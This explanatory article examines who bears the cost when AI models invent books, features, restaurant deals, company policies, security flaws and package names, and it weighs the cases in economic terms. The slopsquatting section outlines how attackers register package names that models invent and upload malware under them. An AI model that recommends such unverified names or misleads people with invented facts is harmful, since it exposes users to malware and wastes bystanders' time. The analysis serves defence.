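# Who bears the cost when AI confabulations burden third parties

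## How an invented answer becomes work for someone outside the conversation

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, sometimes present invented things as real, and the person who has to deal with the invention may never have used the model. Suppose a patron asks a librarian for *Tidewater Dreams*, a nonexistent novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The librarian finds Allende's real novels in the catalogue but keeps looking, because a missing entry could mean a new book, a translation or a misremembered title. InsideHook's *AI References to Fake Books Are Frustrating Librarians* reports that the title came from an AI-generated summer reading list. A freelancer produced the list without checking it, and special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried it in 2025. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, the reference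 librarian Eddie Kristan says requests for nonexistent books began in late 2022 and escalated after the list came out.

### What a confabulation is

A confabulation, which many sources call a hallucination, is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines it in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" by which users may be misled. This definition treats the user as the victim. People outside the conversation, such as a librarian, are covered only under "downstream" impact, which NIST says is difficult to estimate in scale. This section is about confabulations that concern something outside the conversation, such as a product, a book, a court ruling or a person, because those are the ones that lead someone else to go looking.

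A model that writes fluently can still get such things wrong because it learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. Enough examples teach it spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

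Their explanation turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a test set made half of true statements and half of plausible false ones, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generates falsehoods must also be good at this sorting, so the sorting errors set a floor under the writing errors:

> g ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

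Here g is the share of the model's output that is false, m is the share of the test set that it sorts wrongly, V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements it could plausibly make, and δ measures how miscalibrated its probabilities are. The first stage of training tends to make δ small. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When the data have no pattern, sorting is close to guessing, so m approaches one half and the floor on g approaches 100%. A related result implies that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

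Whether an author wrote a book with a given title is probably a similar kind of fact. A model can imitate the author's style to produce a convincing title, but it can't infer from that style whether the book exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that were rare in their training text.

None of this proves that every chatbot must invent books. The floor applies to a model fresh from its first stage of training, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never say anything false. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger theorem, that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, but the theorem is little help in predicting how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask it. The same overview cites evidence that larger models have usable internal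 signals of their own uncertainty. So developers have room to lower the rate, even if common ways of scoring models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), newer models fabricate fewer citations but have not stopped, and researchers have found the problem even in commercial legal tools that query a database of cases before they answer.

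### Who gains and who pays

The developer builds the model. The deployer, often the same company, offers it to others in a product. The user asks the questions. The bystander took no part in the conversation but has to deal with its results. In the reading list case, the freelancer was the user and the library was a bystander. The title passed from the newspapers to their readers and then to the library.

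The developer and the deployer gain fees or an audience, and pay for training, computing and any work on accuracy. The user gets a quick answer, free or by subscription, and risks some embarrassment if it is false. A careful user also spends time checking it. Developers recommend such checking, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, but many errors get through anyway. The librarian may well use the same chatbot at other times, but gains nothing from this conversation and loses working time to it.

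Economists call this an external cost, or negative externality, which is a cost that an activity puts on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. Arthur Pigou described how someone who is paid to serve one person can harm others who have no way to enforce compensation. His example was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the surrounding woods. Internalising the cost means making the party that causes it bear it, so that the party takes it into account when deciding what to do.

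Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. Faulty car brakes can injure pedestrians, who are not customers, as well as the driver. A company may lose far less from harm to non-customers than the people harmed do, so one should expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. For most of the argument, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe but use as a worst case.

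### Why the parties do not strike a bargain

Perhaps the library and the developer could settle this between themselves. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that stopping a harmful activity spares the people it harms but also harms whoever profits from it, so the question is which loss is larger. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the parties would always reach the arrangement that produces the most value, whichever side the law initially favoured. A developer would then prevent an hour of library work whenever doing so cost less than the hour is worth, either to avoid paying the library or because libraries would pay for the improvement.

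Coase thought the assumption of free bargaining "very unrealistic" and listed what a deal takes: finding the other party, making the terms known, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and inspecting whether people keep to it. Nearly all of these steps are difficult for a librarian asked to find an invented title. The patron may have no idea which model produced the title, especially if it came from a newspaper. The developer cannot tell in advance which of the world's libraries an invented title will reach. Each case may take a few minutes or an hour of staff time, which is less than negotiating would take. The user has accepted terms of service, but the library has no contract with the developer, and enforcing one would require showing which model invented each title. Free riding makes a deal even harder, because a more accurate model helps every library, so each does best to let the others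 pay for it.

Coase's example of a harm too widespread for private deals was smoke, which can affect vast numbers of people in all sorts of trades. He accepted that regulation might do better there, though he thought economists overrated it, and he counted doing nothing among the options. His argument therefore does not show that developers should pay, only that where bargaining fails, the starting legal rule stays in place and affects how much harm anyone prevents. In Pigou's railway example, British railways generally owed nothing for the burnt woods because Parliament had authorised the engines, so the uncompensated loss resulted from a legal choice. This is why lawyers and economists look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

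AI might eventually make bargaining easier. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the optimistic case that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, could help people reach agreements that would otherwise be too hard to negotiate. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the time and money spent on searching, communicating and contracting, but warn of congestion. A library's agent might log each wasted search and send a bill, but the library would still need evidence of which model was at fault and a legal right to be paid.

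### Why checking costs more than inventing

A model can write a reference in seconds, but checking whether the cited work exists can take much more time, and money as well. One good match in a catalogue confirms that a work is real, but no single search can show that it was invented, so the searcher has to look everywhere it might be and at some point decide to stop.

An invented reference is hard to spot by its appearance because each part looks plausible by itself. UMKC Library's help page for students, *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, says these references usually combine a real author who works on the topic and a real journal that covers it with a fictional title, date and page numbers. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorted fabricated references by hand and found patterns that included surnames from the right field recombined into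 new teams of authors, and titles that nearly paraphrase real papers. Near-paraphrases are especially awkward because the searcher has to decide whether the user misquoted a real paper or a model invented one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls such references nearly indistinguishable from genuine ones without independent verification.

It takes a lot of searching to show that a reference does not exist. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They first compared the titles with an index built from two large databases of academic work, and matched 95.1% of them. Then they used a language model to discard entries that were not academic references and to clean up garbled titles, which left 1.54% without a match. They looked those up through Google Scholar. Because some real references had always failed to match, they did not declare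 any particular leftover reference invented, and counted only how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before chatbots. That is a sensible way to estimate a total, but a librarian can't use it to decide whether a single requested reference exists. Google Scholar is also becoming less reliable as a check. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of its entries match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

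Scientific citations are easier to check than archival records. Automated checkers can already look them up, and the cost of doing so should keep falling. An archive holds things that exist in one copy and may appear in no catalogue but its own. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Researchers who cannot get a document from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may also suspect that its archive is hiding it. The ICRC's *Important notice* says that a missing item does not mean the archive is hiding something. The reference may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the catalogue number.

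### What the total depends on

Four factors multiply to give the external cost of confabulations over any period:

> external cost = number of answers × share containing a confabulation about something outside × pass-through × cost of handling each one

Users decide how many questions to ask, but developers and deployers influence that number through prices, free versions and the products they build models into. The share of answers that contain a confabulation depends mostly on how the developer trained the model and whether the deployer has it search before answering. It also depends on the question, since models confabulate more often on obscure subjects.

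Pass-through is the share of confabulations that a user fails to catch and passes on to a bystander. The user controls it most directly, though a deployer can make checking easier, for instance by linking each reference to its source. Experience also seems to matter. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, authors who cited apparently nonexistent works had published less than comparable authors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fakes are harder to spot for people who know a literature less well.

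Any estimate of the work a confabulation creates has to count everyone who deals with it. One invented title given to a freelancer can reach many library desks. A false reference printed in a journal can go unnoticed and create no work at first, then take up the time of later readers who try to find it. Third parties can avoid some of this work by ending their searches sooner. Falls expected the Library of Virginia to tell users that it must limit the time it spends on verification. But a shorter search can miss a real record that a longer one would have found.

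The formula is true by definition as long as each factor describes the cases left over by the one before it. An easy mistake is to multiply an error rate from one group of users by a pass-through from another. The two probably rise together, since people tend to rely on a model where they lack expertise, often in fields full of rare terms. The formula also omits the work of taking precautions. If a library asks all its researchers to vet their sources before writing in, even those who never used a chatbot do extra work. The formula does show that the total can rise while the error rate falls. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were still increasing when their data ended in 2025, even as the models were getting better.

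### Burdens that are not confabulation

Complaints about AI from libraries, courts and software projects often combine three burdens, and only the first, confabulated content, counts here. The second is the larger volume of genuine requests and legal filings that people send because AI makes them easier to write. The third is AI-written text that is correct but still takes time to read, often more than a shorter human message would. The Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT writes 15% of its emailed reference questions covers all three, and only some of those emails contain invented references.

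The experience of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, shows that a project's workload can grow even after AI-written junk stops arriving. In *High-Quality Chaos*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes that the project ended its rewards for security reports in February 2026 after a flood of such junk. The junk then stopped, and better reports arrived in greater numbers. By May, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg put the rate of reports at four to five times that of 2024 and said he was working longer hours than ever before. His *Daniel's week* note of April 11, 2026, counts seven new reports in a week, of which the team confirmed one. The other six were not necessarily confabulated, since he writes that the reports that fail tend to describe unclear documentation or ordinary bugs with no bearing on security.

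A more truthful model reduces the first burden but may well add to the others, because more people will find its output worth sending. The extra messages also bring benefits that an invented book never does. Curl's maintainers can fix a real flaw, and a patron who struggled to phrase a question gets an answer. A single email can combine a genuine question that a chatbot made easy to send, several correct paragraphs of background, and one invented catalogue number. Only the time spent hunting for the catalogue number counts towards the external cost of confabulation.

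## Vendors, support desks and software maintainers

*Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how a single false statement by ChatGPT created extra work for Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation people can edit and play back. Adrian Holovaty, one of the site's developers, watches its error logs to see which images scan badly. In the first half of 2025, he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations there. They contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which the scanner could not read.

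Holovaty was "mystified for weeks" until he tried ChatGPT himself. It told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played. Soundslice had no such feature and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised one. The screenshots at least showed that the users had come from ChatGPT. If people had cropped them down to the tablature, he might have taken much longer to find the cause.

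PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* quotes Holovaty telling 404 Media that Soundslice received around 5 to 10 images a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in all. He saw three ways to respond. Soundslice could ignore the uploads and let people get frustrated with it, or put up banners telling ChatGPT users that the feature did not exist, which he thought out of proportion. It could also "just spend a few hours and develop the feature". Soundslice built the importer and changed the wording in its scanner to direct people to it.

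### Was the new feature a loss?

Holovaty gave a figure only for the programming, which took a few hours. He also spent time looking for the cause, and he complained that ChatGPT had made the company look bad to new users by setting false expectations.

Soundslice presumably gained by building the importer rather than letting the uploads fail, since it chose to build it, but the external cost depends on how the company would have fared if ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature. Holovaty would have spent the hours on something he ranked higher, since an ASCII tablature importer was near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year. Soundslice would also have missed what he calls a steady stream of new users. He does not report how many of them stayed or paid, so the net effect could be positive or negative, though it seems quite possible that the company gained overall.

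Holovaty felt "conflicted" because he was happy to add a tool that helps people, but felt that misinformation had forced him to do it. His objection would hold even if the feature made money, because being able to choose what to work on is valuable to a small company.

Soundslice could also make the false claim true with unusually little work. A Hacker News commenter posting as adrianh, apparently Holovaty, wrote that Soundslice had supported tablature for more than ten years and that only the ASCII kind was new. The claim was therefore close to the truth, and the developers could build on existing work. Once they had written the importer, serving each additional user cost almost nothing. The blogger Simon Willison remarked that building it was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch ChatGPT. He is probably right, but that is as much because OpenAI is hard to reach as because the feature was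 easy to write.

Holovaty mentions no payment from OpenAI. Soundslice probably could not have sued for one, since tort law often provides no compensation for lost time and money that do not result from injury or property damage.

### Invented specials and invented places

In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for deals they had seen in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results. PMQ's *Family Owned Pizzeria Beleaguered With Angry Customers When Google AI Goes Rogue* describes two of them: a second pizza for $4 with a small one at the regular price, and a large pizza for the price of a small. The manager, Eva Gannon, said neither deal was real. The summaries also got some menu items wrong.

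Gannon took calls about the specials, and customers shouted at her staff. On August 12 the restaurant posted on Facebook, asking people to stop using Google AI to look up its specials and saying it would not honour the invented ones. It would have lost money on every $4 pizza it sold, whereas Soundslice paid for its importer once. First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025) reports that Google did not reply to the station, though Google's online guide warns that the results may be wrong.

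The standard advice is to check what an AI system says, but the obvious way to check a restaurant's special is to call the restaurant. Gannon herself told customers to "just come to us for any information regarding us". Even a customer who calls and politely accepts the answer takes up a minute of someone's time. Customers who believe the search result too firmly and shout at staff do more harm. Stefanina's did get some support and publicity. Its post drew 409 reactions and 106 comments, many of them supportive, and the television report let Gannon show off the food. Neither article mentions compensation from Google.

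Travellers may not find out that a place does not exist until they are near where it should be. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a list compiled for the betting company Bodog, retells a BBC report about two hikers in Peru who had paid an extra $160 and were setting off for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A local guide who owns a travel agency warned them that there was no such place. The hikers bore most of the cost, and the guide lost only the time it took to stop them. If the hikers had gone on, they would have been at about 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal, and a rescue team might have had to look for them.

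In a case from Tasmania, a bystander bore more of the burden. *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions* (Corry, 2026) lists hot springs there among the places that AI has invented. A tour company's website had recommended the springs, near the small town of Weldborough, in an article written with AI. Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, told reporters that she was getting about five calls a day about them and that two or three people a day were turning up in person. The tour company had used AI and published the article to attract business, but the hotel had no part in it. Some visitors may have bought a drink or a room, which would offset part of Probert's trouble, as the new accounts did for Soundslice.

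It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Local News 8's *AI hallucinated travel destinations for 1 in 6 users* (2026) reports a survey by Greetwell, in which one in six travellers who used AI said it had recommended a place, tour or activity that was not real. Greetwell is a travel concierge company that sells human help, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also counts only travellers who noticed an error, including any who noticed before leaving home and so created no work for anyone at the destination.

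404 Media, which had reported the Soundslice story, faced a similar problem in October 2026. *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) describes dozens of AI-written emails from people with banned Instagram accounts or faulty phone service. One man in Russia had lost 13 years of photographs and videos. ChatGPT suggested that he contact journalists, gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email in English. When the staff began asking such correspondents how they had found 404 Media, everyone who answered named a chatbot.

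Most of this is not confabulation in the strict sense. The address was real, the man had lost his account, and some of the tips were useful. The false ideas were that a newsroom can restore a Verizon connection and that an ordinary account ban is a major story. Koebler partly blames big technology platforms, which make it nearly impossible to reach a human. In effect, those companies save money on customer support, the chatbot sends their customers to journalists, and the journalists answer the mail without pay from the platforms or the chatbot's maker.

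### When a firm's own bot invents the policy

A person who receives a false answer from a bot has a stronger legal position when the answer is about the company that deployed the bot. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

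Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him, which the tribunal described as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, for a total of C$812.02 including interest and fees.

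Moffatt may not involve confabulation. The conversation took place in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision does not establish that the bot used a language model. A scripted bot with an out-of-date answer would have led to the same result. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and it would apply at least as well to a language model that a firm chose to use with its customers.

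In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a new policy limited each subscription to a single device. No such policy existed, and Sam was a support bot running on a language model. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologised publicly and said the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

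Cursor lost customers within days because of its own bot's mistake, so it had a reason to fix the problem without being sued. It could label the replies, restrict the topics the bot answered, or put a person back on the support desk. It had also been saving on support wages. Air Canada was in much the same position. Both firms are deployers that misled their own customers, who had a contract with the company and could complain to it.

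Soundslice and Stefanina's did not choose the bot, could not correct it and saved nothing from its use. A customer who demanded the $4 pizza would have no claim like Moffatt's against Stefanina's, because the restaurant never made the offer, but the restaurant still lost some goodwill. Customers seem to react similarly to a false answer whether or not the business deployed the bot, so reputational pressure falls on the wrong party in these cases. The pressure is worse when the false statement accuses a business of wrongdoing, though that is a matter for defamation law.

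### Security reports to curl

The maintainers of curl had a harder task than Gannon, who knew her own prices. To reject an invented security flaw, someone has to read the report, find the code it refers to and confirm that the attack does not work.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts an example from Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference. In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handled HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report looked credible and included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on it. An invented function is about the easiest kind of fabrication to catch, since a search of the source code finds no match, but the surrounding detail probably made it less tempting to run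 that search first.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 the project was averaging about two security reports a week. He classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", or machine-written junk, and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most reports were neither, and some contained what he called "human slop", which the team often suspected was AI-written but could not prove. He also listed 21 examples of slop, the earliest concerning a flaw from 2023, but did not present the list as complete.

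Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. At two reports a week, the team would have received roughly 50 reports in the first half of 2025, ten of them slop. Those ten would have taken between 15 and 120 hours altogether, though probably well under 120, since that figure assumes every one took the maximum time. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

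The people who sent the reports risked almost nothing. Curl's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of the smallest reward is worth $5 for a few minutes with a chatbot. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered a user's reputation score when the team rejected a report as not applicable, but the user could open a new account. Stenberg also thought many senders believed they were helping. In the cost formula, the bounty raised pass-through because it offered people money to send reports on without charging them for wrong ones.

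Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up the bounty. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed for the same reason as the reputation scores. Public shaming helped a little. He considered a refundable fee for each report but thought it hostile to the spirit of an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. According to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. The project announced the end of the bounty that month and closed it on February 1.

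Between 2019 and July 2025, the bounty paid out more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, which is cheap for software that Stenberg estimates has up to 30 billion installations. Confabulation led to the loss of this scheme, which counts of wasted hours don't include. Honest researchers bore part of that loss because the project stopped paying them.

#### Why the junk stopped

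On February 4 Stenberg posted that ending curl's bug bounty might not make much difference. By April the junk reports had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* he wrote that the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, back to the 2024 level or slightly above, and that many more of the remaining reports identified real bugs. Nearly all the reporters now used AI. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during 2026.

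It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty changed the reports, because too much else changed at the same time. The project left HackerOne, tried GitHub, and came back to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg dates the change in the reports from that return. The AI tools had also improved, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes his view that this was the main reason. Other projects' experience supports him. When he asked on Mastodon, in a poll he acknowledged was informal, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, reported the same shift, and they are unlikely to have all just changed their reward schemes. Money was clearly not the only cause of the junk reports either, since a member of the FOSDEM audience described a 600% rise in them at a project that had never paid a bounty.

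Better models invent fewer vulnerabilities, and their users have better tools for checking them. Maintainers still have many reports to reject, but few of these are now invented. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg said that more than one report was arriving per day. If April's confirmation rate still held, about six reports a week were not vulnerabilities, three times the total number of reports that arrived in a typical week of early 2025.

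Stenberg's accounts mention no payment from any AI developer for the time his team lost in 2025. He told the FOSDEM audience that AI tools had also helped curl by finding more than 100 bugs that every other method had missed. But the team chose those tools and checked their output, so this benefit does not compensate a volunteer for an evening spent on someone else's report about a function that doesn't exist.

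### Invented package names

Coding assistants also invent the names of packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If an assistant writes a command to install a package that does not exist, the installation normally fails, which wastes a minute or two of the user's time and affects no one else.

That changes if somebody registers the invented name. Both registries let anyone claim an unused name without review. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, note which names it invents, and upload malware under one of them. The next user who receives the same suggestion installs it without seeing an error. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, called this slopsquatting. The term is based on typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular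 names.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the task. They then checked the names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not listed. The average was 21.7% for openly available models and 5.2% for commercial ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

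These rates are minimums, since an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real. They also describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and should not be applied to the coding assistants of late 2026. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher scores on a standard coding test tended to invent fewer packages, and that the rate also depended on the programming language and how specific the request was. Models have become much better at coding since then, so the rate has probably fallen. But the number of requests has risen, and an attacker needs only a few invented names that come up often.

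Whether a model repeats the same invented package names matters more than how often it invents names on average. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names with a few repeated queries, but has no use for names that never recur.

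Users do follow such advice. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. The name was plausible because the AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool with that name, but users install the tool through a differently named package. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and within three months it had more than 30,000 downloads. Download counts cannot show how many came from a chatbot's advice. Lanyado also found the false installation instruction in the documentation of an Alibaba research project, where people could read it without using a model.

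#### What registries and maintainers can do

A registry can block an invented name in advance or remove a malicious package after someone reports it. Blocking works for a name that many people request, such as huggingface-cli, but it works poorly as a general policy. Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different invented names, and most names appeared in the output of only one of the 16 models. The registry would have to maintain a huge list that changes with every new model, and it would refuse some names that honest programmers might want later. Removal requires someone to read the code, decide whether it is malicious and warn the people who installed it. Maintainers of real packages can register likely variants of their own names, which is a small task for each name but is necessary only because of somebody else's model.

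With much less effort, the developer or deployer of a coding assistant can have it look up each package name in the registry before it shows the code to the user. This would stop most of the failed installations because a registry's public list, unlike a library catalogue, is complete. A lookup offers no protection once an attacker has registered a name, because the package then exists. The assistant would also have to consider how old the package is, who published it and how many people use it. Developers can also reduce the errors through training. Spracklen and colleagues cut one model's rate of these errors by about four-fifths with additional training, but the model then wrote worse code.

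Microsoft's GitHub owns the npm registry and pays to run it. GitHub also makes Copilot, a coding assistant, so it has some reason to weigh the cost of invented package names against the cost of preventing them, at least for names that come from Copilot. The Python Software Foundation has no such product and depends on grants, sponsors and donations. In January 2026 Anthropic committed $1.5 million to it over two years, largely to improve the security of PyPI and the rest of the Python ecosystem. The money may well pay for more screening than invented names have so far made necessary, but it is a gift, and its size does not depend on how many package names Anthropic's models invent.

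## Librarians, archivists and journal reviewers

In *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026), Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, says that before ChatGPT she could assume any citation someone sent her referred to a real work, even if it was hard to get. She says invented references have become harder to spot as chatbots have improved. She now has to work out whether a cited work exists, as well as where to find it.

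### Searching for a work that does not exist

Eddie Kristan, the reference librarian who spoke to 404 Media, starts by searching for the title in his own library's catalogue. If that fails, he tries WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. An ordinary book should be there, so a title missing from both makes him suspicious, though it could be a zine, a broadcast or another item libraries seldom catalogue. He may then trace the title to a service such as Kindle Direct Publishing, where people can sell AI-written books. In other cases, the patron mentions that a chatbot recommended the book, and Kristan has to explain that the chatbot probably made it up.

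Librarians could often avoid a search by asking at the start where the title came from. According to Vergano, the Library of Virginia intends to ask researchers to disclose when a source came from AI. The curl project added a similar question to its security report form, and people soon stopped admitting that they had used AI. Library patrons have less reason to hide it, since they have no reward at stake. But some don't know that a title came from AI, because they found it in a newspaper.

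Ten of the 15 books on the 2025 summer reading list did not exist, as Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* notes. Kristan's patrons asked for the same invented titles, so after identifying one as fake he could presumably answer the next request for it in a minute. Private conversations with chatbots make more work for librarians, because each can produce a title that no librarian has looked for before.

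A journal citation gives the searcher more to check because it names a volume and pages. When a colleague of Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, could not find two recent articles, Waite opened the journal issues that should have contained them and found different articles there. She immediately concluded that the two articles were not real, according to Retraction Watch, a news site about problems in published research. This is about as close as anyone gets to proving that a reference is false, but citations of real works can also contain false details. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recalls an 1887 paper on dysentery by Jaroslav Hlava. Somebody who knew no Czech mistook its title for the author's name, "O. Uplavici", and nobody corrected the error until 1938. A librarian who searched for that author and gave up would have missed a real paper.

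How soon it is reasonable to stop depends on how complete the catalogue is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the puzzling titles a library receives are real, and that WorldCat lists 95% of real books. If a title is not in WorldCat, the chance that it is real drops from 50% to about 5%:

> (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose an archive's catalogue describes only half of its documents. After the same failed search, there is still a one in three chance that the document exists, so the archivist has to look elsewhere before saying with any confidence that it doesn't.

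The ICRC warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano names two inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC adds that patrons may need to look into a reference's "administrative history" to establish whether it is genuine. This presumably means finding out whether the archive ever numbered or moved its files in a way that would match the reference, which few patrons could do without an archivist's help.

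### Answering the patron

Marcyk accepts that she cannot prove a work does not exist, so she describes her search. She tells the patron, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it," and says that she is not seeing it there. The patron learns where she looked and may remember a detail that makes another search worthwhile. The Library of Virginia plans to announce a time limit on searches, which would be easier on staff but would tell the patron less about whether the item is real.

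Some patrons trust the chatbot more than the librarian. Alison Macrina, who runs the Library Freedom Project, which trains library workers on the ethics of technology, told 404 Media that patrons get defensive about chatbots' recommendations. Librarians also told her project that people treat them like robots on library chat services. The problem is probably worse for archives, because many keep some records closed, which makes a patron's suspicion that they are hiding something plausible.

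The ICRC responds to that suspicion by offering innocent reasons why an item may be missing, which a patron can accept without feeling foolish. Its notice also directs people to the ICRC's online catalogue, where they can repeat the search themselves, and to published scholarship that cites the archive. The catalogue is the better source because published scholarship now contains invented references too.

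Part of the notice is out of date, though. The ICRC writes that chatbots do not conduct research and cannot indicate that no information exists. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and some admit that they don't know. A patron who has seen a chatbot do either may well discount the rest of the notice.

### What the 15 percent counts

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the library's emailed reference questions, the only widely quoted figure for how often libraries meet this problem. Only some of those questions include invented citations, and she did not say how many, so the share of emails with an invented source is unknown but below 15%.

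Other outlets repeated the claim less precisely. Paul, in *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, applied the 15% to all the reference questions that Falls's staff receive, which would include those asked in person or by telephone. Falls's estimate covers only emailed questions. People who ask in person may well bring invented titles too, but ChatGPT did not write their questions. Vergano's article also does not give the number of emails or explain how the staff recognise ChatGPT's writing, which is hard to do reliably. The figure is best read as an experienced department's impression of its inbox in late 2025.

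That impression matches what other librarians report. Ojala expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as the problem became better known, but wrote in spring 2026, "The requests keep coming." Maguire's *What is an AI hallucination?*, a help page from San Diego State University's library, says that staff often see students looking for items that don't exist.

### Surveys of library staff

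*Survey on Academic Library Workers' Experiences with Requests for AI-Generated Articles* (Laird, Marrese and Williams, 2025) may yet provide a better count. It was designed to measure how common these requests are, with one questionnaire for staff who process interlibrary loans and another for reference librarians. Interlibrary loan is a good place to look because each request names a particular article and somebody has to record whether a library could supply it. Both questionnaires closed on September 17, 2025, but the team does not appear to have published results. The results may overstate how common the requests are, because participation was voluntary and people who had never received one had less reason to spend 10 to 15 minutes answering.

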